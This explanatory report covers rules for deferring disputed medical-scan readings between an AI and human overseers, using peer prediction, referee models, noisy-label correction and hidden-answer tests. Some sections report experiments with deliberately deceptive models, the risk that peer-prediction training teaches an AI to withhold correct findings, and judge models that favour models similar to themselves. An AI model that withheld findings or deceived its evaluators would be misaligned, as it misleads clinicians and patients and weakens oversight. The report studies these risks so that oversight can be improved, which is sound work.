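If the source says "clear" instead, the expert expects the opposite, and the expected score is

0.8 · log(0.2/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.8/0.5) = −0.64

Answering honestly therefore gives the higher expected payoff, as long as the target and the expert are honest too. The theorem generalises this result. It assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning that before seeing any answers they agree on the probability of every combination of private answers. In the example, they all accept the 80%. Under this assumption, honest answers from everyone form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, so nobody can expect to gain by being the only one to change strategy. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff.

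"Honest" here means that a model reports its own answer, even if that answer is wrong. A model that mistakes a scar for pneumonia and says "pneumonia" is honest. Other equilibria can earn the same reward. If every model swapped "yes" and "no" and the experts expected this, the answers would predict one another just as well. The same reversal made World 1 and World 2 impossible to tell apart.

The shared prior is most likely to fail in the disputes that matter most to a deferral rule. Suppose the AI has learned to detect a faint sign of pneumonia that other models miss 80% of the time, and the expert doesn't know this. If the AI reports "pneumonia", the expert predicts that the target will agree, but the target usually says "clear". The AI's expected score is −0.64 if it honestly reports "pneumonia" and 0.19 if it says "clear". Training on this score would teach the AI to withhold findings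 that other models usually miss.

A fuller answer could fix this. Suppose the AI writes that it sees a faint opacity that most readers overlook. An expert that understands the remark will predict that the target will answer "clear", so the honest answer will score well. This requires the expert to have some knowledge of what other readers miss.

Qiu and colleagues prove a second theorem for models with different priors, provided that the priors of participants and experts are random draws from the same population. Honesty is then approximately the best strategy if there are at least

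(16B/ε) · log(B/ε + k/δ)

participants and as many experts. Here B limits both how strongly one answer can predict another and how much the priors differ, ε is the most that a model could gain by lying, k is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a yes-or-no question with B = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,310 of each. Smaller groups may still work, but the theorem doesn't promise it. It also doesn't remove the problem of the faint sign, because an AI that knows something the others don't is not a typical member of the population.

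### A very small model supervising larger ones

In practice, Qiu and colleagues got good results with far fewer models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate, and then tried to reverse the damage. The participants were four copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one of them instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM, which has 135 million parameters. They trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than the same training with pairs chosen by a 7-billion-parameter judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the outcome.

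They also tested how well each method could tell honest answers from deceptive ones when the participants were much larger than the model supervising them. Judges did worse than random guessing on deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked even when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the supervising model, and it tended to improve as the gap widened. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the supervising model to a juror. A juror who can't work out the case alone has to rely more on an informant, so an honest informant helps more and a dishonest one does more damage.

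The method can fail when many participants are deceptive. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still tended to score higher when the group was evenly split, but results were mixed with three deceivers. Disputes over scans mostly involve honest mistakes rather than deception, but a mistake shared by most of the models could score highly in the same way.

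### Can the score settle a single dispute?

A score that ranks models well on average may be a poor guide to whether any one answer is correct. Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct. It was 0.19 for the best expert, which had half a billion parameters, slightly negative for a 3-billion-parameter expert, and −0.16 for a 7-billion-parameter expert. A 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24.

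The researchers note that such correlations are low whenever one measure is continuous and the other is either right or wrong. This explains only part of the result. If half the answers are correct and scores follow a bell curve, a score that separated right from wrong perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.80. Under similar assumptions, a correlation of 0.19 means that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one about 61% of the time.

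The same model scored higher with honest instructions than with deceptive ones on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models involved. Averages over whole subjects were more informative, but the correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy varied from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A hospital would need labelled cases to find out which of these subjects its own scans resemble.

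Peer prediction also has very little information to use when the answers are only "yes" or "no". If the expert's probabilities are consistent, the AI's answer helps to predict the overseer's exactly as much as the reverse, because Pr(B | A)/Pr(B) always equals Pr(A | B)/Pr(A). The two parties therefore earn the same score from predicting each other. Having both predict a third model's answer breaks the tie. But if the expert expects models to agree more often than chance, whichever party gave the same answer as the third model scores higher, so the third model's answer decides the dispute.

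Written explanations contain more information, and Qiu and colleagues mostly scored answers of 300 to 1,000 words. A hospital that wants to try the method should therefore collect each party's reasoning as well as its diagnosis. Even then, the score is better evidence about which of two models to trust in general than about which one read a particular scan correctly.

### How similar models' errors are

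A referee, like an expert panel, can share one party's blind spots. Several studies have measured how often different models make the same mistakes.

Kim and colleagues examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

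Choosing a referee from another company helps only a little. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs of similar accuracy. Accuracy mattered more. In their regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers 13.5 points more often than an average pair. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

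On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always the same, so the useful measure is how often two models err on the same cases. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that for yes-or-no answers becomes

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Calculating the expected agreement requires each model's accuracy, so a hospital would again need some trusted labels. The full version of the measure also handles several options and uses the probability each model gives to each one.

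Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. All nine models they tested as judges also gave higher marks to models more like themselves, after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had reversed their order.

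Language models seem to share errors in forecasting too. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 questions that had already resolved. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The 0.77 probably overstates how similarly the models reason, because both errors are measured from the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered close to 50% on every question would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if the small differences between their forecasts were random.

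All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, the models were most biased on much the same topics as people were. A model trained on human writing may therefore share errors with the overseer as well as with the AI. But the comparison with people covers only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared on later questions.

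Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested newer models that differ much more in design. They compared Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no reasoning, with three language models that explain their verdicts: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All four judged essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies against written criteria, and any verdict that differed from the human label counted as an error. On the errors that Jev made most confidently, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the models' errors were independent.

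Some of these may not be mistakes. On most of the collections with graded scales, Jev and the language models gave lower ratings than people did, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions. If so, the models agreed because none of them had access to the conventions, much as Grayzel's judges had no way to give a 4 or a 5.

### Choosing referees and deciding how many to use

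The best way to choose a referee is to try several on disputes that a biopsy or a later outcome has settled. The hospital should count separately how often each one sides with the AI when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Suppose the AI is right in half of disputes and the hospital is considering two referees:

| Referee | Sides with the AI when the AI is right | Sides with the AI when the AI is wrong | Disputes decided correctly |
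|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, similar to the AI | 95% | 60% | 67.5% |
| Weaker model, less similar | 70% | 30% | 70% |

The weaker model decides more of these disputes correctly, even though the strong model may be much more accurate on ordinary scans. A verdict for the AI raises q to 0.61 if it comes from the strong model and to 0.70 if it comes from the weaker one. A verdict against the AI lowers q to 0.11 if it comes from the strong model and to 0.30 if it comes from the weaker one, so the strong model's verdict is more informative in that case. A hospital that knows these rates can use verdicts from both models.

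A small test can lead to the wrong choice of referee. On 200 of Grayzel's proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human graders most often of the three inexpensive judges. DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed most often on all 1,000 proofs, and Gemma-4-31B did on a different collection of proofs. If a hospital has too few settled disputes to measure the rates, it can choose referees from different companies that don't share a base model with each other or with the AI. But these precautions don't guarantee independent errors, as the Google and Writer models show.

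Adding more referees helps little if their errors are similar. When k forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has an error correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro puts the figure at 1.3), ten are worth 1.26, and no number of them is worth more than 1.3. At a correlation of 0.2, within the range that Spiro cites for people, ten forecasters are worth 3.6.

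Using groups of judges also produced small gains at most. The majority vote of Grayzel's three models agreed with the human graders on 86.3% of proofs, compared with 87.3% for the best single model. Requiring all three to pass a proof gave 87.9% agreement, which is too close to the best model's score to show which method is better. Carro and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy when they enlarged panels of AI judges from three to seven.

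The mix of models mattered more in their study when judges discussed a case after the debate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges gave up a correct minority view 16.5% of the time and corrected an incorrect one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers also gave the judges in the mixed panels different personas, so the benefit may not come only from mixing models. If a hospital can use only copies of one model, it should collect a separate verdict from each copy without letting them discuss the case.

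Rao and Callison-Burch tested something very close to a deferral rule, in which Jev decides the cases where its confidence is high and a language model decides the rest. Even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight, the combination was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. With more expensive language models as the second judge, the largest gain was 1.7 points. The second judge can only help in cases where Jev is wrong and it is right, and there were few of these.

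## Training the rule on proxy labels

Panels, outcomes, consistency checks, retrained models and AI referees can all indicate whether the AI or the overseer was right in a dispute, but each is sometimes wrong. The hospital can still train a good rule on labels from these sources if it knows roughly how often each source is wrong in the AI's favour and how often in the overseer's.

### Preparing the labels

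Before collecting verdicts, the hospital should decide which party wins disputes that stay unresolved. This default is a policy and should not be used to label training data, because it would count every unresolved dispute as a win for the same party. The hospital can leave those disputes unlabelled, as long as they resemble the resolved ones.

The hospital then records each proxy's verdict separately, with a note of which way that proxy tends to err:

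| Proxy | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|
| Panel from the overseer's profession | Towards the overseer |
| Follow-up that counts untested patients as healthy | Against the AI when only the AI reported disease |
| Retrained version of the AI's own underlying model | Towards the AI |
| AI referee that knows less than the AI | Towards the overseer where the AI's extra knowledge matters |

A proxy's verdict is stronger evidence when it goes against the proxy's usual leaning. For example, the earlier panel that shared the overseer's blind spots sided with the overseer in 45% of the cases where the AI was right, and with the AI in 10% of the cases where the overseer was right. A verdict for the AI therefore multiplies the odds that the AI is right by 5.5 (0.55/0.10), while a verdict for the overseer only halves them (0.45/0.90).

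### Why a cut-off of one half can fail

Suppose World 1's 150 disputes are of two types, which a model can tell apart from the scans:

| | Disputes | q(x) | AI right | Overseer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 90 | 0.8 | 72 | 18 |
| Type B | 60 | 0.3 | 18 | 42 |

The hospital already has both answers to each dispute, so deferring takes no extra work. Always using the AI gets 90 disputes right, and always using the overseer gets 60. The best rule uses the AI for type A and the overseer for type B, and gets 72 + 42 = 114 right.

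The hospital doesn't know these numbers and has only the panel's verdicts. The panel sides with the AI in a share s of disputes, where

s = 0.55 · q + 0.10 · (1 − q) = 0.10 + 0.45 · q

The share is 46% for type A and 23.5% for type B. A model that treats the verdicts as correct learns these two shares. Both are below one half, so the rule defers every dispute and gets 60 right, 30 fewer than if the hospital had used the AI throughout.

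The AI is the better choice when q is above one half. Putting q = 0.5 into the formula gives s = 0.10 + 0.225 = 0.325, so that is the right cut-off for the panel's share. Type A lies above it and type B below, and the rule gets 114. In general, if a proxy misses a share m of the AI's wins and wrongly gives the AI a share f of the overseer's, then

q = (s − f) / (1 − m − f)

and the cut-off for s is (1 − m + f)/2. When m and f are equal, the cut-off is one half, so a proxy that errs equally often in both directions needs no correction. The formula requires m + f to be less than 1. Without that assumption, the reversed values of q (0.2 and 0.7) would fit the same verdicts, as World 2 fitted the records of World 1.

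Moving the cut-off is enough because s rises with q, so the verdicts already rank the two types correctly. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) similarly argues that a model classifying particles can learn the ranking from noisy labels if error rates depend only on the true class, and that the only difficulty is finding the threshold.

### Noise-corrected losses and soft labels

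The hospital can also change the training so that the model estimates q(x) directly. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) gives a correction that Natarajan and colleagues published in 2013. Write ℓ(AI) for the loss on a dispute if the AI was right and ℓ(overseer) for the loss if the overseer was. The corrected losses are

after a verdict for the AI: [(1 − f) · ℓ(AI) − m · ℓ(overseer)] / (1 − m − f)

after a verdict for the overseer: [(1 − m) · ℓ(overseer) − f · ℓ(AI)] / (1 − m − f)

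For this panel, the loss is 2 · ℓ(AI) − ℓ(overseer) when the label is 1 and 1.22 · ℓ(overseer) − 0.22 · ℓ(AI) when the label is 0. This is like replacing the labels 1 and 0 with 2 and −0.22. The new labels average 0.46 × 2 − 0.54 × 0.22 = 0.80 across type A, which is the true q, and 0.30 across type B.

Labels outside 0 to 1 can make training unstable. With a logarithmic loss, a network that memorises individual scans could push the corrected loss down without limit. A safer version, called forward correction, leaves the labels unchanged and converts the prediction instead. The model outputs q, the program converts it to the expected share 0.10 + 0.45 · q, and an ordinary loss compares that share with the panel's verdict. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) uses a term of this kind to train models that correct the answers of particular groups of people.

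A soft label is a probability used in place of a yes-or-no label. The panel sides with the AI in 37% of all disputes, so the average q is (0.37 − 0.10)/0.45 = 0.60. Starting from that average, Bayes' rule gives a soft label of 0.89 after a verdict for the AI and 0.43 after a verdict for the overseer. A model trained on these labels estimates q at 0.64 for type A and 0.54 for type B, so it always uses the AI and gets only 90 right. The two estimates are too close together because both types started from the same average. The hospital should use each type's new estimate as its next starting point, recalculate the labels and train again. On the second round, the estimate for type B drops to 0.48 and the rule gets 114 right. Further rounds bring the estimates towards 0.8 for type A and 0.3 for type B.

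Soft labels make proxies easy to combine, because each result multiplies the odds by a factor. In a type A dispute, a panel verdict for the overseer lowers q from 0.80 to 0.67. A failed consistency check then cuts the odds to a sixth, as in the earlier example, which lowers q to 0.25. A passed check would instead raise q from 0.67 to 0.73.

Multiplying the odds again assumes conditional independence. If three radiologists always miss the same things, treating their three verdicts in the overseer's favor as separate evidence would lower q from 0.80 to 0.33 and reverse the decision.

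If the panel also judges new disputes, the hospital can get about 120 right instead of 114, but the panel has to read every type B scan. In type B, a verdict for the AI raises q from 0.30 to 0.70, so the hospital should follow the panel there. In type A, it should keep using the AI whatever the panel decides.

### When the assumed error rates are wrong

According to *Peer Loss Functions*, most corrections of this kind need the error rates to be known. The choice between two parties is more forgiving than an estimate of q, because any cut-off between 0.235 and 0.46 separates the two types. If the hospital has the 10% right but guesses the other rate, the results are:

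| Assumed share of the AI's wins that the panel misses | Cut-off | Disputes decided correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 60 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 114 |
| 45% (true) | 0.325 | 114 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 114 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 90 |

The hospital can detect some guesses that are too high. If the panel missed 60% of the AI's wins, q for type A would have to be 1.2, which is impossible because q can't exceed 1. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, prove that in general, the share of any kind of case that gets a given label is an upper limit on how often cases that should have the other label get that one by mistake. Here, the panel can't miss more than 54% of the AI's wins, because it sides with the overseer in only 54% of type A disputes.

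The verdicts can't show that a guess is too low, because they are compatible with a panel that never errs. Assuming such a panel leads the rule to defer everything. To rule out that assumption, the hospital needs some disputes that a biopsy or a later outcome has settled in the AI's favour. Thirty would be about enough here. If the panel missed 45% of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from 27% to 63%, and almost any value in that interval leads to the right choices.

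These calculations also assume that the panel errs at the same rate on both types. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) explains that most earlier theory did too, and then analyses error rates that vary from case to case. Suppose type A scans contain a faint sign that radiologists tend to overlook, so the panel sides against the AI in 75% of the type A disputes where the AI is right, but in only 10% of such disputes in type B. The panel now sides with the AI in 22% of type A disputes and 34% of type B disputes, which reverses the ranking.

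Across both types, the panel misses 62% of the disputes the AI gets right, which gives a cut-off of 0.24. The rule then sends type A to the overseer and type B to the AI, and gets 36 of the 150 right. Separate cut-offs of 0.175 for type A and 0.5 for type B would bring that back to 114. The settled disputes therefore have to include both types, especially scans that the experts are likely to misread in the same way.

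### Learning the error rates along with the classifier

Dawid and Skene's method estimates judges' error rates from their answers alone. *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) also uses the images being labeled. A neural network estimates the probability of each true answer from the image. Each person who labels images, called an annotator, has a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each answer when a given answer is true. Multiplying the network's probabilities by an annotator's matrix predicts that annotator's label. Training adjusts the network and all the matrices together to make these predictions match the recorded labels.

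A good match doesn't determine q by itself. The panel's shares of 46% and 23.5% fit an error-prone panel with q at 0.8 and 0.3 as well as they fit a perfect panel with q at 0.46 and 0.235. Tanno and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the loss based on the sum of the matrices' diagonal entries, which are the rates at which annotators are right. Among the explanations that fit the labels, this penalty favours the one with the least reliable annotators.

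The penalty provably leads to the true matrices under two main conditions. Annotators must, on average, be more likely to give each answer when it is true than when any other answer is true. Each image must also have a single true answer that the network could in principle learn to find.

The second condition is a problem for disputes. In the running example, the least reliable panel that fits the data misses 54% of the AI's wins and wrongly credits the AI with 23.5% of the overseer's wins. This puts q at 1 for type A and 0 for type B. Those values are too extreme, but they happen to lead to the right choices. If the true values were 0.8 and 0.6, the same reasoning would again give 1 and 0, and the rule would wrongly send type B disputes to the overseer. Liu and Tao's error-rate estimator has the same weakness because it uses the upper limit as its estimate. Both approaches need some disputes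 that the AI almost always wins and others that it almost always loses.

Tanno and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with four simulated annotators who were right only 45% of the time on average. One annotator systematically used the wrong class names. With labels from all four, the network reached 81.2% accuracy, compared with 52.3% for an ordinary network trained on the majority vote. With one label per image, the network reached 77.7% and the ordinary network 36.0%. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and the researchers attribute this small drop to an unexplained robustness of deep networks. In tests on handwritten digits, every method's accuracy fell steeply once the annotators were too unreliable to meet the first condition.

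Another test used real labels for heart ultrasound images, from six sonographers and two people without expertise. The method separated the two groups and produced a more accurate classifier than competing methods did. The answer key covered only images on which three more senior sonographers agreed, so the test left out the images that divided them.

The method assumes that annotators err independently of each other and that their error rates don't depend on the image. Tanno and colleagues call the second assumption a limitation because most disagreement arises in difficult cases. A faint sign that most radiologists miss violates both assumptions, and the estimated matrices would not show this.

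### Training deferral on a consensus

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, train a whole deferral system, CL2DC, without clean labels. A gating model looks at the image and chooses between the AI alone, one particular expert, or the AI combined with one particular expert. With three experts, it has seven options. Training has three steps:

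1. Take the majority vote of the experts on each image, and train a classifier on those votes.
2. Combine the experts' answers and the classifier's predictions into a consensus label, and keep the label if its estimated chance of being correct is above 0.5.
3. Train the AI, the gate and the module that combines answers to match the consensus labels, with a penalty if the AI decides fewer than a set share of cases alone.

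Zhang and colleagues fix that share, called the coverage, because experts usually do better than the AI, so an unconstrained gate would almost never choose the AI alone. A workload target therefore largely determines how many cases the AI keeps, and the consensus labels influence only which ones.

The researchers summarised performance as the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, where higher is better:

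| Images | Experts | CL2DC | Best competing method | Answer key for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 3 simulated | 88.9 | 81.2 | Dataset's own labels |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 2 simulated | 91.5 | 90.2 | Dataset's own labels |
| Galaxies (Galaxy Zoo) | 2 simulated | 93.6 | 92.7 | Volunteers' answers |
| Colon tissue (Chaoyang) | 3 real | 88.9 | 87.9 | Experts' majority vote |
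| Mouse bone (MiceBone) | 8 real | 85.3 | 82.5 | Experts' majority vote |
| Chest X-rays (NIH) | 3 real | 91.5 | 90.1 | Experts' majority vote |

CL2DC ranked first in every test, but the tests with real experts used those experts' majority vote as the correct answer, so the AI was marked wrong whenever it contradicted all of them. Those results show that CL2DC predicts the majority well, but not that it can detect when the majority is mistaken. In one Galaxy Zoo example, the gate chose the AI when both experts were wrong, but those experts were simulated to err at set rates.

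Whether the consensus label itself can side with the AI against every annotator depends on the formula in the second step, a weighted average that Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller proposed in *CROWDLAB* (2022). On a yes-or-no question where all n annotators contradict the classifier, the classifier wins if

W · (p − ½) > n · w · (P − ½)

Here p is the probability that the classifier assigns to its own answer, and P is how often annotators, on average, match the majority vote. W is the classifier's weight, which depends on how often it matches the majority vote, and w is the annotators' average weight, which depends on how often they agree with each other.

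For the chest X-rays, the three radiologists matched the majority on about 89%, 94% and 80% of scans, and the AI on 85%. About half of the scans showed the finding, so W is roughly 1.23 and w is roughly 0.51. The AI can therefore outvote three unanimous radiologists only if its confidence is above about 97%. For the colon tissue, the AI matched the majority on only 73% of images, while two pathologists picked at random agreed on at least 85%, so its weight is too low to outvote unanimous pathologists at any level of confidence.

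Even where the arithmetic allows a correction, the classifier can't correct an error that the annotators consistently share. It was trained on their majority vote, so if they all overlook a certain sign, it learns to overlook it too. It can correct only occasional errors, where all the annotators misread a scan of a kind they usually read correctly. CROWDLAB accepts any classifier, so a hospital could use its own independently trained AI instead. But CROWDLAB would reduce that AI's weight each time it contradicted the majority, even when the AI was right.

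Pitawela and colleagues also train on CROWDLAB's consensus labels when they have no clean ones. But they still need trusted labels to match a new user with one of their models. They have the user label a small set of cases with known answers, and accept the user only if the AI does better on that set.

### Predicted disagreement is a poor target

A hospital could train a model to predict where the AI and the overseer will disagree and defer those cases, but some of those deferrals may gain nothing. Disagreement is easy to learn because the records contain it, and this method avoids estimating q(x), the probability that the AI is right when the two disagree. However, the gain from deferring is d(x) · (1 − 2q(x)), which depends on q(x) as well as the disagreement rate d(x). If the two disagree on 40% of scans of some kind and each is right half the time, deferring those scans gains nothing.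 Deferring gains 8 percentage points on scans where they disagree only 10% of the time but the overseer is right in nine out of ten disputes.

*When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. A dispatching rule then chose a few aspects for which to add human judgments, and a statistical model predicted the paper's average reviewer score. When the rule chose the two aspects with the largest predicted gap between the AI and human scores, the average error was 0.08 to 0.14 points larger than under one of the best rules. Choosing two or three aspects at random was about as bad, with an average error 0.08 to 0.17 points larger.

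That better rule multiplies how strongly an aspect affects the final score by how much of the human judgment remains unpredictable once the AI's scores are known. If an AI rates every paper's clarity one point too high, it always disagrees with the reviewers, but subtracting a point corrects this without asking them. When picking three aspects, the rule always chose rigour, originality and significance, so a fixed list did just as well. A hospital should likewise check whether a short list of scan types does as well as a trained model.

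The study provides limited evidence about q(x) because Tan and colleagues treated the human judgments, which a language model had extracted from existing reviews, as correct. The results show which human opinions are worth asking for, but they don't show when the AI is right and the humans are wrong.

The overseer's accuracy can also change once a rule selects the cases. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, had 226 people classify 150 galaxy images each. Participants who saw mostly one class were less accurate on that class than those who saw a more balanced set. Deferral rules can easily create such an imbalance. In chest X-ray data where about 3% of training images showed a collapsed lung, three common methods deferred a tenth of all cases but 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs. If radiologists saw only type B scans and their accuracy in those disputes fell from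 70% to 60%, the best rule would get 108 right instead of 114.

### When q(x) could be on either side of one half

Even when the error rates are known exactly, a small sample can leave it unclear whether q(x) is above or below one half. The correction divides by 0.45, which more than doubles the margin of error. With 60 verdicts on type B, the 95% confidence interval for q(x) runs from 6% to 54%.

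Doubt about the error rates can make the range wider still. Suppose there are 100 disputes of a further type, C, and the panel sides with the AI in 37 of them. The hospital knows that the panel wrongly gives the AI 10% of the overseer's wins, but knows only that it misses between 13% and 54% of the AI's. Then q could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.75, and a larger sample would not narrow that range. Ignoring sampling error, the options compare as follows:

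| Policy for type C | Right if q = 0.35 | Right if q = 0.75 | Largest shortfall against the better party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the overseer | 65 | 25 | 50 |
| Use the AI | 35 | 75 | 30 |
| Use the AI in a random 62.5% of disputes | 46 | 56 | 19 |
| Follow the panel in each dispute | 89 | 57 | 18 |

The main argument for keeping the overseer is accountability. Tan and colleagues argue that a qualified person should keep the final say in consequential decisions. They add that an AI's errors are correlated across cases, so a single mistaken belief about the AI could harm every patient with that kind of scan. But radiologists who share a blind spot also make correlated errors, and the overseer could decide 50 more disputes wrongly than the AI would have.

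Worst-case regret treats the two parties alike. For each choice, the hospital works out the largest number of extra disputes the other party could have got right, then picks the choice with the smaller number. If q lies between L and U, the regret per dispute is at most 1 − 2L for the AI and 2U − 1 for the overseer. The AI is therefore the better choice when L + U is greater than 1, which means the midpoint of the range is above one half. This favours the AI for type C and the overseer for type B, where using the AI could get up to 53 fewer disputes right and keeping the overseer could get at most 5 fewer right.

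The method's weakness is that the choice depends entirely on the two ends of the range, which are often the least certain numbers the hospital has. If the lower end for type C were 0.20 instead of 0.35, the choice would switch to the overseer.

Randomly assigning each dispute to one of the parties reduces the maximum regret further. The share of disputes given to the AI that minimizes this regret is (2U − 1)/(2(U − L)), or 62.5% here. However, two patients with identical scans could then get different decisions by chance, which is hard to justify to them if the only purpose is to hedge.

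A third decision-maker performs best in the table, even though this panel leans towards the overseer, because it can treat individual scans of the same type differently. With more than two possible diagnoses, it may also be right when both parties are wrong. The drawback is that experts have to read every disputed scan of that type, so it makes most sense for serious decisions and scan types with few disputes.

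Random assignment can also provide trusted labels, if following the AI reveals something that following the overseer would not. When only the AI reports disease, for example, only following the AI leads to a biopsy. If the hospital normally follows the overseer but follows the AI in 20 of the 100 disputes at random, it makes at most 6 more wrong decisions on average and may make up to 10 fewer. The 20 trusted labels it gets are too few to distinguish an AI that is right in 60% of such disputes from one that is right in 50%, so the approach is worthwhile only if many more disputes of this type will follow. Over 1,000 of them, following the wrong party could lead to up to 500 more wrong decisions.

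If the hospital can do a biopsy without otherwise acting on the AI's diagnosis, it should randomise only the biopsy. If both answers lead to the same tests, the hospital will learn the outcome anyway, so random assignment adds no information. The hospital should also fix the number of trial cases in advance. Otherwise it may be tempted to stop as soon as the range for q excludes one half, which is more likely to happen by chance the more often it checks.

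## Testing the rule before relying on it

A hospital can test its training procedure on another task where the right answers are known. It can't check the rule itself on the disputes that made proxy labels necessary, because nobody knows who was right in them.

### The hidden-answer test

The tuberculosis data from Dhaka, which include a genetic test result for every X-ray, would suit such a test. The hospital would proceed as follows:

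1. The AI and a radiologist read every X-ray separately, and the hospital locks away the genetic results for all scans on which they differ.
2. It collects proxy labels for these disputes, as it did for pneumonia, and trains the rule on them.
3. It fixes every setting, including the cut-off, and writes down how many disputes it expects the rule to get right.
4. It unlocks the results and scores the rule once, on disputes that it kept out of training.

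The score means little without something to compare it with. Suppose the test contains 150 disputes of the two types from World 1: 90 of type A, where the AI is right 80% of the time, and 60 of type B, where it is right 30% of the time. The results might be:

| Policy | Disputes decided correctly |
|---|---|
| Always use the overseer | 60 |
| Always use the AI | 90 |
| Confidence routing (defers 20 of type A and 40 of type B) | 94 |
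| Rule trained on proxies (defers 10 of type A and 50 of type B) | 104 |
| Rule trained on the real answers (defers all of type B) | 114 |
| Perfect routing | 150 |

The proxies would hardly be worth using if the proxy-trained rule couldn't beat confidence routing, which follows Chow's rule and needs no proxies. Here the rule gets 14 more disputes right than always using the AI, and it would get another 10 right if the proxies had no errors. No rule that can only tell type A from type B could get the remaining 36 right, so better proxies would not help with them.

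Small leaks of the answer key can spoil the test. Canavan and colleagues scored label-free methods against hidden answers in much this way, and they barred the methods from using the share of true statements during training. But some of their probes separate true statements from false ones without showing which group is which. For those, the researchers chose the labeling that better matched the answers, which used the key to choose between World 1 and World 2. The methods failed even with that help, so it doesn't weaken the finding, but it would make a success hard to trust.

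### How far a success carries over

A good result on tuberculosis shows only that the proxies were good enough for tuberculosis. Suppose that on tuberculosis the panel misses 10% of the AI's wins and wrongly credits the AI with 10% of the overseer's wins. A cut-off of one half is then correct. On pneumonia, where the panel misses 45% of the AI's wins, the same cut-off would defer every dispute, as in the earlier example.

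Tasks with answer keys also favour the proxies. A key usually exists because some test or expert can settle the question, and experts who can settle a question are likely to make better panel members. Canavan and colleagues warn that even their own, deliberately difficult datasets may lack problems that occur in real use. A bad result is more likely than a good one to carry over to tasks without keys. If the procedure fails on a task that experts understand well, there is little reason to expect it to work on one that they don't.

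The hospital can learn more by repeating the test on several tasks and on unfamiliar cases, for example by training on scans from fixed machines and testing on scans from the portable one. Each time, it should compare the score with the prediction it wrote down in step 3. It will have only a prediction for the real disputes, so a record of accurate predictions is more useful than one high score.

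AI oversight researchers use a similar design called sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed placing a model between people who know less than it does about a task and people who know more. The less knowledgeable group tries to supervise the model as well as the experts would. In the comments on her post, Cotra agreed that training should use no expert data, which is the same rule as locking away the key. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software planning, where users can't fully specify or check what they want, and measures success by the gap between non-expert and expert supervision.

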